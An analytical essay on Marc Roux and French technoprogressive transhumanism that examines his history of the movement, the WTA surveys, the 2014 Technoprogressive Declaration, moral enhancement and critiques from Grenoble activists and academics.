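# Marc Roux's technoprogressive transhumanism: public governance and fair distribution of enhancement and AI

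## Marc Roux and the meaning of "technoprogressive"

Marc Roux is a French writer and activist who chairs the Association française transhumaniste – Technoprog (AFT-Technoprog), the main transhumanist organisation in France. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Roux is a left-wing transhumanist. He wants public authorities to govern the technologies that change human beings, including artificial intelligence (AI), and everyone to share in the benefits. Transhumanists who think this way call themselves technoprogressives. The word came to France from the United States, where the sociologist James Hughes did most to spread it.

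Roux trained as a historian of Byzantium, which he admits is an unusual start for a transhumanist. In *Why are you Transhuman(ist)?*, he writes that his doctoral work on identities and borders among the peoples of the Balkans taught him that all borders are porous, "including those of humanity". He left academic life, spent years in trade unions and left-wing parties, and taught for ten years in the Paris suburbs. *Marc Roux*, a note from the Paris music research institute IRCAM, says he taught in higher education, but Speakers Academy's *Marc Roux* says he taught in secondary schools, which fits better with his departure from academic life. He later moved to Greece.

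Roux co-founded AFT-Technoprog in 2009 and has chaired it since 2010. He is also an affiliated scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the technoprogressive think tank that Hughes runs. He has spoken at the French National Assembly, and the national ethics committee has heard him as a witness. In 2016 he published *Technoprog*, a book on transhumanism "at the service of social progress", with Didier Coeurnelle, a fellow officer of the association and a campaigner for longer healthy life. He explained what he means by "technoprogressive" in a lecture on 28 January 2017, *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre*.

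### Enhancement and the three currents

Transhumanists want enhancement, the technical improvement of human capacities, such as lifespan, cognition or mood, beyond the treatment of disease. French has no settled word for it. The philosopher Olivier Rey, a critic of the movement, hesitates between *amélioré* (improved) and *augmenté* (augmented), and the vocabulary causes quarrels. Roux says that for American transhumanists a "posthuman" is only a greatly improved human, while many French-speaking critics hear "after the human" and assume something inhuman. Rey (2019) reads the word that way in *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, where he holds that people enhanced as far as the programme promises would no longer be humans but beings of another order.

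Transhumanists also disagree among themselves, mostly about politics. The libertarian or extropian current leaves enhancement to individual choice and markets. It formed in Southern California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute. Hughes (2012) writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that the Extropians expected the state to become irrelevant and blamed government regulation for the slow pace of medicine. Hughes spent years arguing with them, so his account is not neutral.

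Singularitarians centre their view of the future on the Singularity, a predicted point at which advances in AI change civilisation so much that nobody can foresee what follows. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed the idea in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous. A Singularitarian need not care much about enhancement. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reports that some argue every other human project is pointless compared with bringing about a quick and good Singularity.

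Technoprogressives hold that technological progress frees people only if technology is democratically regulated and available to everyone. Their early disputes with the other two currents were about whether new technologies need publicly funded research and safety rules, and whether fair access to enhancement requires universal health care.

In practice, people mix these labels. When IEET surveyed its readers in 2013, a little over 400 replied and 48% called themselves technoprogressive. Of the technoprogressives, 63% also supported Singularitarianism to some degree, and 14% picked a label from the libertarian right. The currents are better thought of as positions in a debate than as separate groups.

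### From "democratic transhumanism" to "Technoprog"

Hughes first called his position "democratic transhumanism". In his 2002 essay *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he complained that libertarian transhumanists cared only about individual liberty and had little interest in solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals". His book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) developed this complaint into a programme, arguing for transhumanism and for a social democratic stance within it. In a later talk, *Democratic Transhumanism* (2006), he explained that liberty needs solidarity, that regulation has a legitimate role, and that everybody should get equal access to the technologies as soon as possible. He said speed mattered because, if the Singularity comes, a society that has already spread the technologies widely has the best chance of avoiding an unequal outcome.

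In 2012 Hughes wrote that left-wing transhumanists had dropped "democratic transhumanism" for the "more mellifluous" word "technoprogressive". A reading list from IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015) includes a 2005 essay on "technoprogressive social democracy" by the American writer Dale Carrico, who later became one of the movement's harshest critics. The list also includes a 2013 text by Roux on the values of French "techno-progressivism".

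The fullest short definition dates from November 2014, when Hughes spoke at TransVision, a conference that AFT-Technoprog hosted in Paris. The abstract, IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014), states that technological innovations can emancipate people when democratic and transparent regulation has secured their safety and efficacy and they are "then made universally and equitably available". Under this definition, regulators first establish that a therapy or device works and does no undue harm, and society then owes it to everyone. A shorter version in IEET's *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) keeps safety and fair distribution but leaves out the word "democratic".

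Roux himself put it much more bluntly in 2017, telling his audience that technoprogressivism is, in shorthand, "un transhumanisme de gauche", a transhumanism of the left. He offered this as a summary of *Citizen Cyborg*, and it suits that book, but it goes further than the 2014 definition. A conservative who believes in a strict drug regulator and public health insurance could agree with Hughes's sentence but would find it hard to accept Roux's.

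Amon Twyman ties the term less closely to the left. Twyman, who led the British Institute for Social Futurism, helped to draft the Technoprogressive Declaration at the Paris conference and presented it to followers as a text for "transcending the traditional politics of Left and Right where possible". *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF* (Twyman, 2014) describes technoprogressivism as opposition to authoritarianism and to inequality of opportunity. Equality of opportunity is a weaker demand than universal access, and many liberals on the right would accept it.

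Roux's shorthand describes the people who use the label better than Twyman's hope does. The definition doesn't exclude the right, but few people on the right have adopted the label. Respondents to the 2013 survey could choose several political labels, and almost all the technoprogressives chose at least one from the left: 69% picked a liberal or social democratic one, 64% one from what Hughes grouped as the New Left (green, feminist, anti-racist), and 34% something more radical. Moderates made up 22% and conservatives 2%. *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (Hughes, 2017), which reports a second survey and appeared a few weeks after Roux's lecture, lists the fourteen statements that technoprogressives most often agreed with. Two of them are that government should provide basic medical insurance and that wealth concentrated at the top is a great social concern.

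### Roux's history of the movement, and the surveys behind it

Roux told his audience that transhumanism had changed without its critics noticing. Modern transhumanism began in California, in a milieu he calls individualist and libertarian, with little concern for health risks, the environment or social fairness. French commentators discovered it in the early 2000s and described it as it had been at the start. But from the late 1990s, he says, its activists and many of its thinkers had been moving towards positions "less radical and more progressive". As evidence, he cites the founding of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce in 1998, the founding of IEET, which he dates to the same year, and Hughes's election as head of the WTA in 2002. He says Hughes then dropped the openly transhumanist name and the WTA became Humanity+.

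Several of these dates are wrong. The WTA does go back to 1998, but IEET's *2022 Progress Report 2023 Plans* (2022) dates the institute's founding to 2004. Hughes has also given 2005, probably by mistake, because the institute took over the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies from the WTA in November 2004, according to the journal's *Journal History*. Hughes became the WTA's first executive director in the spring of 2004, according to his resignation letter in *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), and gave up the post in November 2006. The WTA changed its name later, in 2008 according to Rey and in 2009 according to Hughes. Hughes meant to stay on the board as secretary, so he may have had a say in the renaming, but it was not the act of a newly elected leader.

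The corrections weaken Roux's story but don't refute it. The WTA of 1998 was already more academic and politically broader than the Extropians, so the change did begin before French critics arrived. But the specifically technoprogressive part of that change, the think tank and the book, dates from 2004, and by Roux's own chronology those critics had already found the movement by then. Roux also leaves out a setback. By Hughes's account, libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the WTA's board, pushed out the left, and went on to dominate the transhumanist community with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Hughes was on the losing side, but he describes a movement whose members leaned left while its institutions moved in the opposite direction, which doesn't fit Roux's account of steady progress.

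His explanations also don't quite fit the change he describes. He suggests that the young libertarians of California became powerful industrialists who could no longer say whatever they liked, and that many convinced transhumanists avoid the word for tactical reasons. These pressures would make people more careful in public, but they wouldn't move them to the left.

Roux said internal surveys had found that, of the organisation's 2,000 or so members, more than 40% identified with technoprogressivism and about 20% were libertarians, the second-largest current. *Politics of the WTA* (2006), which Hughes posted to an extropian mailing list that January, gives results from the first two surveys. The table totals his figures by group.

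| Political group | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian (including "European liberal") | 23% | 22% |
| Socialist | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, green, social democrat, US-style liberal, radical | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative and far right | 4% | 2% |
| Advocates of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Roux's figure for libertarians is accurate if European liberals are included, but without them the 2005 share falls to 15%. The surveys do not support his figure for technoprogressives. "Technoprogressive" does not appear among the answers in 2003 or 2005, and all the left-leaning answers together come to 35% in 2003 and 38% in 2005. In the third survey, in 2007, 16% of respondents identified specifically as technoprogressive. Hughes reports that the left outnumbered libertarians and conservatives combined by two to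 one in that survey, which would put the left at a little over 40% if libertarians were near 20%. Roux most likely counted the whole left as technoprogressive. Some of them surely would have accepted the label, but the surveys did not record them as doing so.

Hughes has interpreted the surveys differently over time. In 2006, replying to libertarians who accused the WTA of being a socialist organisation, he stressed that left-wingers made up less than 40% of it. In 2012 he wrote that the left had outnumbered its rivals two to one in all three surveys, although his own table gives about 1.3 to one for 2003 and 1.6 to one for 2005.

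All of these percentages describe the people who chose to answer. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, reports more than 1,100 respondents in the two early surveys, which were taken when the association was growing fast. The 2,000 members Roux mentions would fit about 2004, since Hughes counted some 3,800 active members in late 2006, after a doubling, and about 5,000 in 2007. We also can't infer much about respondents' views on particular policies from a left-wing answer. Carrico (2009), in *james hughes flogs for robot cult*, objected that only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists supported a basic income, which Hughes had presented as part of what the movement stood for. Carrico gave no count, but the political labels in the WTA surveys can't refute the objection either.

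Only 46% of the transhumanists who answered the 2007 survey agreed that humans and posthumans would be able to live together in one society and polity. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Jesse Reynolds (2008), writing for an American group critical of human genetic modification, took this to mean that most members foresaw serious conflict. That infers a lot from a failure to agree. But the result ought to worry a technoprogressive more than the choice of labels, because Hughes's programme depends on such a common society.

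### The French association

In France the left-wing version had less competition. Roux recalls an anonymous website, Les Mutants, run by about ten people from 2002 to 2008, a few supporters of freezing the dead for later revival, and some young free-market liberals whose fierce arguments about transhumanism kept them from organising. AFT-Technoprog adopted the technoprogressive label from the start and became the only lasting and visible organisation. Roux dates its founding to 2009. The sociologist Le Dévédec (2017), in *Les acteurs du transhumanisme*, gives 2010 for its official creation, and the state register lists it as active from 8 February 2010 (INSEE, *Situation au répertoire SIRENE*, 2025). The founders probably started work some months before registering it.

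Roux's association was tiny for years. In 2017 he said that membership had doubled annually for three or four years, from a little over ten people to more than a hundred, and that the number of sympathisers had grown from a hundred to a thousand. He called the growth "properly exponential", which fits his figures, but a hundred members is few for an association with the invitations he lists from universities, employers' forums and hospitals. Humanity+ claimed nearly 6,000 members worldwide in the same year, according to Le Dévédec.

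The association still operates. The register listed it as active in April 2025, and IEET's *Affiliates* still lists Roux as the association's chair. Its Strasbourg group held a public discussion of new forms of consciousness in March 2026 and a *Débat citoyen* on health and technology that June. None of these records includes a membership figure. The Strasbourg group's notice for the March event, AFT-Technoprog's *Café-Débat*, defines technoprogressive transhumanism as transhumanism that takes care not to neglect political, economic, ethical or environmental issues. This definition is much milder than Hughes's demand for regulation and universal access, and the notice does not mention the left.

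## The egalitarian case for publicly governed enhancement

Critics of transhumanism often say that it will produce a humanity moving at several speeds, with inequalities even harder to bear than today's. In his 2017 lecture, Roux said that technoprogressives accept this criticism and don't brush it aside. They still want enhancement, but under public control. He didn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

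1. Humanity has no fixed essence, and people can now alter their own biology.
2. In an unequal society, new technology first strengthens those who already have power.
3. This holds for all technology, so it is no reason to reject enhancement in particular.
4. People are born with unequal bodies and minds, which also causes social inequality, and enhancement could reduce these differences.
5. Public authorities should therefore regulate enhancement and open it to everyone.

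The first four steps come from the lecture, although Roux posed the first as a question, asking whether the human being has an essence or is always becoming something else. His association answers that the human being is "neither fixed nor predetermined" in its self-description, which appears on Live Forever Club's *AFT*. The fifth step comes mostly from the Technoprogressive Declaration of 2014, which says that everyone must get the therapies. Roux didn't say this in the lecture, though he asked for a democratic transhumanism, the widest possible debate and stricter testing. The Declaration also warns that technology could worsen inequality, but it contains nothing like his third and fourth steps.

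The fourth step, the most unusual for a left-wing argument, is Roux's claim that intervening in biology could make it easier for everyone to flourish. He insisted that technoprogressives would still fight social inequality, and that chance would never disappear from people's lives. He also expected longer lives to reduce the influence of social class. At present people go through school, training, work and retirement once, which gives them roughly one chance to succeed. With many more healthy years, they could alternate between training and work and start over several times.

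### TransVision 2014 and the Declaration

AFT-Technoprog devoted its first international conference, TransVision 2014, to this social question. It took place from 20 to 22 November at ESPCI, a physics and chemistry school in Paris. The announcement, Kurzweil Library's *TransVision 2014* (2014), raised the question of how "human augmentation" could serve social justice, and the organisers offered a platform to people who feared it would increase inequality. Twyman confirms that some speakers openly opposed transhumanism.

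The most detailed account of the conference is hostile. In February 2015, Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group critical of technology, published a satirical report narrated by a malfunctioning cyborg from the year 2211. The cyborg counts 80 people in a half-empty lecture hall, about twenty of them speakers, and names three American funders: Humanity+, IEET and the Terasem foundation of the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. According to the report, Roux kept repeating that "another transhumanism is possible".

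A small group drafted the Declaration on the Friday evening. Hughes (2014), in *Technoprogressive Declaration*, lists the participants as the members of AFT-Technoprog, Twyman, David Wood of the London Futurists, and himself. He later counted a dozen participants and more than a hundred eventual endorsements. The text calls for technologies to be "well-regulated and made universally accessible in strong and just societies". It also calls for governments to spend far more on research into anti-ageing therapies and to give everyone access to the results as they appear.

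The Declaration also states that there is "no distinction" between therapies and enhancement. A public health service that pays for treatment but not for improvement needs that distinction to decide what to cover. Without it, a healthy person who wants a better memory has the same kind of claim as a patient with dementia, and the Declaration has no rule for choosing between them when money runs short.

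Participants at TransVision 2017, held in Brussels that November, reaffirmed the text and clarified it. They now rejected any "hard" distinction between therapy and enhancement, a position that is easier to defend, and argued that society also gains from interventions that raise average health. They wanted abundant clean energy, healthy food and affordable healthcare "with no-one left behind", and a democracy in which the loudest and richest voices don't prevail. They also said regulation should be "adaptive and agile". Roux and Coeurnelle signed the press release, which urged the World Health Organization to include longevity in its programme for 2019 to 2023.

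### More testing and faster approval

In the lecture, Roux said that no one can claim in advance that a new technology is harmless. He therefore defended a precautionary principle, provided people apply it reasonably. Under this principle, uncertainty about a serious danger doesn't excuse failing to guard against it. He said companies should run many more risk studies than they do now before selling innovative products. Yet the Declaration his own association helped write calls for reforming the regulation of drugs and devices "to speed their approval".

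The two demands are compatible if most of the delay comes from paperwork, or from running studies one after another that could run at the same time, because reform could then shorten the wait and leave room for more tests. Neither text makes this argument. Such reform would also help least with the therapies technoprogressives most want, because researchers may have to follow people for a very long time to learn whether a treatment adds ten healthy years or causes harm in the eighth. A regulator could allow sales before the studies finish, but Roux asked for the tests to come first.

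Hughes has moved further from Roux's position since then. In *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* (2021), he writes that technoprogressives "reject the precautionary principle", although they want thorough research on every technology and would like its effects to be reversible. In *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, written after the American election of November 2024, he calls for "liberalized and streamlined" clinical regulation, especially for enhancement and longevity therapies. Roux's caution makes most sense for these therapies, because a healthy person has more to lose from a badly tested drug than a dying patient has. A government that wanted a technoprogressive safety policy would have to choose between Roux's position and Hughes's.

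### A worked example

Suppose a therapy adds ten healthy years to anyone's life. At first, only the richest tenth of the population can afford it, but later the state supplies it to everyone. These figures are invented.

| Expected healthy years | Richest tenth | Poorest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the therapy | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| On sale to the richest tenth | 82 | 60 | 22 |
| Supplied to everyone | 82 | 70 | 12 |

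While only the rich can buy the therapy, the gap grows from 12 years to 22, as the critics fear. Supplying it to everyone removes the ten years that the therapy added. Everyone is then better off than at the start, but the original 12-year gap remains because the therapy does not change the jobs, housing and habits that damage poor people's health earlier.

The delay also does permanent harm. If 100,000 people outside the richest tenth die each year, and universal supply arrives after twenty years, two million people will have died without a therapy that richer people could buy, and nothing done later can compensate them. This is a good argument for the Declaration's call for access to therapies as they are developed, and for its objection to regulatory delay.

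Equal access can even widen the gap in lifetime earnings. Suppose a rich person earns €100,000 a year, a poor person earns €20,000, and both work through the ten extra years. The rich person earns another €1 million and the poor person another €200,000, so the gap grows by €800,000. The fresh start Roux hopes for would help here only if the poorer person could afford to retrain, and lifelong access to education, which the Declaration demands, matters more for that than the therapy does.

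The therapy also leaves inborn differences in place. If one person's genes allow 55 healthy years and another's allow 70, ten more years for each leaves them 15 years apart. Doctors would have to give more to the person born with less to close that gap. Roux's fourth step requires this kind of priority, but universal access doesn't provide it, and a policy of raising the average could easily leave it out. And if everyone's memory improves by the same amount, the same people will still win a fixed number of good university places.

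### The critics from Grenoble

Pièces et main d'œuvre began as a reaction to a nanotechnology cluster in Grenoble. Roux (2015), in *Transhumanism and Degrowth*, describes the group as openly neo-Luddite, after the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. The group's *Call from the Chimps of the Future* (2014), a leaflet that opponents handed out at the doors of TransVision 2014, fits that description. It compares transhumanism to Nazism and tells readers to "destroy machines". Its title refers to a remark by the transhumanist Kevin Warwick about people who refuse to become cyborgs.

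Left-wing transhumanism doesn't reassure the group Pièces et main d'œuvre. Its October 2016 essay *Ecologisme et transhumanisme*, signed TomJo, sets the libertarians aside to attack social democrats like Roux and Coeurnelle. TomJo acknowledges that their book *Technoprog* supports redistributive medicine and opposes a two-speed humanity, but accuses people like them of letting the transhumanist wolf into the green sheepfold.

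Roux's third step fails against opponents like these, who already believe that technology in general serves the powerful and conclude that people should resist it. It works only against someone who accepts other technologies and objects to enhancement alone. Even then, it assumes that enhancement will spread as earlier inventions did. A family that can't afford a telephone at first can buy one later and lose little by waiting. But if enhancement made the rich better at winning jobs, money and political office, they could use their lead to keep others out. Roux called the risk of greater discrimination "very real", but he didn't explain why this lead would fade.

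The group's better objection is about choice. Its report on TransVision argues that people who refuse an innovation end up excluded from a society that has reorganised itself around it. Nobody had to own a smartphone in 2014, to use the report's example, but without one it was hard to keep in touch with people who organised their lives through theirs. Pièces et main d'œuvre also found support for this argument from a speaker at the conference. According to the report, the surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre said that parents who declined to select embryos for intelligence wouldn't hold out for long, unless they wanted their children to become the servants of the others.

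Roux responded at the conference by defending both the right to choose enhancement and the right to refuse it. The organisers had invited deaf people who refuse cochlear implants, electronic devices that provide a sense of sound, and he told them that they and the transhumanists were both resisting the normalisation of the body. The report objects that he would have said the same to deaf people with implants. He surely would have, and there is nothing wrong with that, since a right to choose has to cover both. But the right may be of little use to someone who loses a job by refusing. Universal access removes one cause of exclusion, lack of money, but it may also make refusal harder to excuse. A law could forbid employers and schools to demand enhancement. Such a law would fit Roux's general position well, but the Declaration does not propose one.

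In *Sans limites*, Le Dévédec (2021) makes a more academic case that enhancement becomes a demand that people adapt. He borrows the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis's contrast between autonomy, in which people decide together on the rules they live by, and mastery, in which they try to use technology to escape natural limits. He argues that transhumanism is part of the pursuit of mastery and teaches people to improve themselves to suit an accelerating capitalism instead of changing the economy. He quotes AFT-Technoprog's statement of values and Roux's hope of a life free of most disease and ageing, alongside Max More's extropian principles.

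Distributing enhancement more fairly doesn't answer this objection, because a society can distribute the pressure to perform quite equally. However, the quotations aren't enough to support the whole argument. They prove that Roux and More both want to overcome biological limits, but not that a person with ten more healthy years would be any less willing to join a union or vote for a different economy.

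Roux replies to political critics of transhumanism that they confuse two questions. In 2017 he said the basic transhumanist question is what we think a human being is and how we should take responsibility for our power over our own evolution, and he called this question independent of any political interpretation. That is fair for the first half, since a socialist and a libertarian can agree that human nature isn't fixed and still disagree about politics. But the second half is already political, because taking responsibility "collectively", as he put it, means deciding who may alter whom, at whose expense and with what safeguards.

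Separating transhumanism from politics also fits badly with Roux's own programme. In the same lecture, he said his association wanted to put social questions back at the centre of transhumanism and demanded a democratic version of it. He can consistently say that the idea of enhancement doesn't belong to the right, but not that politics is external to transhumanism, since he objects to the Californian version precisely because of its politics. When the philosopher Luc Ferry wrote that "we ourselves" will now direct evolution, TomJo asked whether "we" meant the people or the technocrats. Roux needs to answer that question too, and "the widest debate" only begins to answer it.

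### Moral enhancement

Roux's most ambitious hope is to improve people's moral behaviour by biological means. He said that the human brain has hardly changed in 200,000 years, and that aggression, the urge to dominate, the need to possess and a narrow empathy suited Palaeolithic life better than ours. He suggested that unless these tendencies improve, nothing fundamental may ever change, and every revolution may end where it began. He took the idea partly from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu and partly from the French biologist Henri Laborit. He called it a hypothesis that still needed checking.

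Roux (2016) goes into more detail in an earlier essay, first published in French in November 2015. He writes that Laborit's rats, when threatened in one another's company, fled, submitted or dominated, and he sees the same urge to dominate in family quarrels and failed diplomacy. His list of possible remedies includes drugs, electrical brain stimulation, neural implants, genetic changes, and empathy training using virtual reality. He was confident that neuroscience would "sooner or later" confirm how little our emotions have changed. But in a footnote he reports a hypothesis from Hughes that early farming societies curbed the most aggressive men, who therefore had fewer descendants. If this is right, our inherited emotions are less fixed than Roux assumes.

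Roux rules out imposing any particular morality when deciding what counts as an improvement. He hopes that dialogue between cultures will produce a consensus on the qualities people might want to strengthen, such as compassion, tolerance, curiosity and a sense of humour. Individuals would choose freely, and parents would choose for their children within the limits of child protection law. The only coercion he accepts is coercion "that we decide to impose on ourselves", which could mean a personal resolution or something very different, a law passed by a majority.

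Roux's argument is weakest on children. A child whose parents alter its temperament before birth has not consented to the change. Roux replies that living things are too complex for anyone to control fully, so the child will remain free, just as upbringing doesn't determine a person's destiny. This may well be true, but it addresses determinism and leaves the objection about consent unanswered. Such unpredictability also makes the technique less useful, because parents can't count on having a kinder child.

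Voluntary choice is also hard to reconcile with his reason for urgency. Roux warns that technology is enabling smaller and smaller groups to commit massive violence, and that moral enhancement might therefore become necessary for humanity's survival. But the people most drawn to domination have the least reason to volunteer for treatment. If a handful of them can do catastrophic harm, a programme that everyone else joins won't prevent it. A compulsory programme might do better, but he has ruled it out.

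Pièces et main d'œuvre objects that this approach takes the politics out of social conflict. It argues in its 2016 essay that owners, elected officials and administrators act on their interests, so the task is to overthrow them, not to make them nicer. Roux has a partial defence, because he said in 2017 that new techniques don't replace education, law or political action. But his pessimism about unimproved human beings creates a problem for his programme. If the urge to dominate has spoiled every earlier reform, it could also spoil the public bodies meant to govern enhancement, since people with ordinary Palaeolithic brains would run them.

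### The environment

Roux told his 2017 audience that technoprogressives constantly raise health and environmental risks. The Declaration gives little support for this claim. Hughes conceded in 2021 that it "did not directly address the climate emergency". The Declaration called only for work with movements against existential risks and for international cooperation against natural and man-made threats. The 2017 clarifications mention clean energy, but they came ten months after Roux's lecture.

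Roux had written about ecology before then, but what he wrote helped his opponents. The Grenoble essay quotes an April 2016 article in which he argued that no idea should be excluded in advance if it could help bodies adapt to their environment. He thought humans were "infinitely" more malleable than the planet in the short or medium term. TomJo takes this as surrender to ecological damage, and also as social Darwinism that leaves the weak to die. Roux wants everyone to have access to the means of adapting, so the charge of social Darwinism is unfair. The charge of surrender is harder to dismiss, because altering people to tolerate a damaged environment does nothing to stop the damage.

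AFT-Technoprog took a different line in 2020 in the Viridian Declaration, or Manifesto. Its opening, quoted in *The Viridian Manifesto* (Wood, 2021), calls it essential to change collective and individual behaviour to stop global warming and biodiversity loss. The association proposed heavy investment in research, limited use of nuclear power, and geoengineering only where people could reverse it without new technology. It also argued that longer lives go with lower birth rates. This programme is the association's and not necessarily Roux's, but it is much closer than the 2014 text to the priorities he had described. Hughes welcomed it, though he noticed that it avoided genetically modified crops, which are far more controversial in France than in the United States. Wood, who had helped to draft the 2014 Declaration, asked his readers what the new manifesto lacked, and his own answer included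 the words "economics" and "politics".

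## The quarrel with libertarian and Silicon Valley transhumanism

In his 2017 lecture, Roux accused the first transhumanists, the Californians around Max More, of individualism and of neglecting health, the environment and social equity. He also called their milieu *scientiste*, meaning that they trusted science to solve any problem. He pointed out that this milieu grew up while neoliberal economics was spreading through the English-speaking world, though he didn't claim that one had caused the other.

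Roux's charge about health concerns the risks that new products pose to their users. The Extropians did think a great deal about health more broadly, because they wanted to end ageing.

According to Roux, AFT-Technoprog also rejects some of the Californians' boldest hopes. Many members deny that anyone could defeat death for good. They argue that a mind always depends on some finite physical support, which can never encompass the whole of reality, so nobody could be certain of surviving forever. The association doesn't support freezing the dead. Roux thought that copying a mind into a machine was probably very far off, and that the result might well be a different person.

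### The libertarian case

More can defend himself better than this portrait suggests. In 1999, at an Extropy Institute conference in Berkeley, he presented *A Letter to Mother Nature*, which Dorthe (2019) discusses at length in *Malédiction des objets absents*. Speaking for humanity, More thanks nature for her work but complains that she did "a poor job with the human constitution", since people age and die, remember little, control their impulses badly and distrust strangers. He proposes seven amendments, which would end ageing, sharpen the senses and the intellect, and let people choose the form of their own bodies.

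Some of this is close to Roux, whose case for moral enhancement starts from the same complaint about aggression and narrow sympathies. More also expects individuals who transform themselves to build "relationships, cultures, and polities" that are richer and freer than before. He thinks better societies follow from freer individuals, whereas Roux wants democratic institutions to guide the change from the start. Dorthe objects that the letter includes only humanity and Mother Nature, and leaves out the businesses, laboratories and political conflicts that shape any real technology.

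More's politics are clearer in his other texts. Early versions of his Extropian Principles praised "spontaneous order", which arises from free exchange without central direction. Later versions replaced it with the "open society", which opposes authoritarian control but is less tied to the market. Roux reported with surprise that even More's wife, Natasha Vita-More, now says he isn't a libertarian, and this revision gives her remark some support.

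More's best argument is in his Proactionary Principle, which he wrote in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to count what people would lose without it, as well as the harm it might do. Regulators have a reason to neglect that loss, because the people killed by a drug they approve can be identified, while the people who would have been saved by a drug they held back cannot. Libertarians add that people disagree about what counts as an improvement, and that a state with the power to decide for everyone may decide badly.

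Roux agrees with much of this. He wants adults to choose freely and rules out imposing a morality on them. But he disagrees about who should test the products and who should pay for them. More's argument is weaker on these points, because unsafe products harm people who had no means of judging them, and the freedom to buy a therapy is worth little to someone who can't afford it.

The libertarian side is divided over how much regulation matters. Ray Kurzweil, whom Dorthe quotes, holds that it has had very little measurable effect so far, and compares disputes such as the one over stem cells to stones in a river, which flows around them. If he is right, More has little reason to object to regulation. More's claim that restrictions lead to deaths implies that governments do have power over technology, which Roux's position also requires. Transhumanists and their critics both often say that people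 will go to more permissive countries. The conservative political scientist Francis Fukuyama replies that this is no reason to give up on legislation, since a country can still ban enhancements from its own sports and examinations.

### "Le transhumanisme réel"

Roux concedes that the libertarian transhumanists he criticises have become economic giants, and that they are mostly the ones who make "le transhumanisme réel", transhumanism as it actually exists. The phrase recalls "le socialisme réel", the term for what the Soviet bloc had built as opposed to what socialists had hoped for.

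He named Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Facebook shareholder who had been an important supporter of Donald Trump. Roux added, "Ce ne sont pas des progressistes !" ("They are not progressives!"). As examples of their industry's work in AI, he cited deep learning, Google's driverless car, IBM's Watson and Google DeepMind. His examples for the human body were a Google contact lens that would measure blood sugar, and research on ageing at the company Calico and the SENS foundation.

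The list is weaker evidence than Roux thought. It shows who had the money and the engineers in 2017, but gives little reason to think that anyone had gone beyond human limits. According to Dorthe, Kurzweil refuses to be called a transhumanist. Driverless cars don't enhance people, and most of the AI on the list improves machines rather than human capacities. Google's sister company Verily dropped the contact lens in 2018, before it reached patients. Dorthe warns against assuming that such investments must produce results, a mistake he finds in the biologist Jacques Testart, a prominent French critic of transhumanism.

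The concession also weakens his complaint that French critics missed the movement's turn to the left. He blamed a customary French distrust of America, English terms with no French equivalent, and a love-hate fascination with the power of the technology companies. But if those companies make transhumanism as it actually exists, criticism of them isn't outdated. It may be unfair to Roux's association but still right about the people with the most influence.

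Some critics had noticed the difference anyway. The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, one of the movement's fiercest French opponents, spoke at AFT-Technoprog's first public conference in January 2011. Dorthe reports that he declared himself "in perfect sympathy" with the association. Besnier later distinguished it from a brutal American transhumanism. Pièces et main d'œuvre had also noticed the left-wing version, and attacked it directly.

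### An embedded researcher

Gabriel Dorthe's thesis is the best independent evidence about Roux's association. Dorthe joined its mailing list in March 2010, a few weeks after the association was officially created, and asked Roux for the minutes of a board meeting. Roux told him the minutes were for members, so he joined as member number 10 and paid his own subscription. In February 2011 Roux invited him onto the leadership's private mailing list, which let him attend the monthly online meetings and read almost all the working documents. By March 2018 he had sent more than 600 messages to the leadership's lists.

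Dorthe wanted to be neither a transhumanist nor an opponent of transhumanism. He saw quarrels and hesitations that do not appear in any published manifesto, but he depended on the goodwill of people he had come to like. His thesis is therefore most convincing where its findings are awkward for them.

Dorthe largely supports Roux's account of the history. Ultra-liberals dominated the movement only briefly, and most transhumanist associations, including those in France, Italy and Britain, have taken technoprogressive positions since the early 2000s. Humanity+ has not, although Roux used its evolution as his main example.

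Members of AFT-Technoprog, including its leaders, disagreed about the left-wing label more than Roux implied in his lecture. Roux is a long-standing member of ATTAC, which campaigns against unregulated globalisation, and his favourite slogan, "un autre transhumanisme est possible", adapts the anti-globalisation slogan "another world is possible". Few other French members used his version. In 2017, after long debates, the association chose an official slogan that mentioned neither technology nor the left, "Être humain, demain" (to be human, tomorrow).

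Dorthe's findings are more damaging to Roux on the environment, which he accuses the Californians of neglecting. Dorthe found that transhumanist activists took very little interest in ecological problems. They didn't deny climate change, but most seemed unconcerned by it. Members of AFT-Technoprog sometimes discussed figures on environmental damage, but those discussions usually petered out. In 2017, then, Roux was describing what he hoped the association would do more than what it did, though it may have improved since its Viridian Declaration of 2020.

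Dorthe also describes transhumanists as a public for technological promises, people who follow and interpret what laboratories and companies announce but don't build the technologies themselves. They worry about losing control of technology far more than they dream of omnipotence, which makes them more sympathetic than the common picture of power-hungry engineers.

A left-wing majority among such people can't decide what Google develops, but it could change laws, public research budgets or public opinion. The thesis records how little success AFT-Technoprog had with any of these. Newspapers never took up its press releases. Its leaders tried several times to attract politicians to their conferences, and one Socialist deputy came to TransVision 2014. In December 2017 one of the leaders complained that they were "too few, lukewarm and disorganised". Others believed they had slowly shifted the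 French debate, and Dorthe thinks both feelings were justified.

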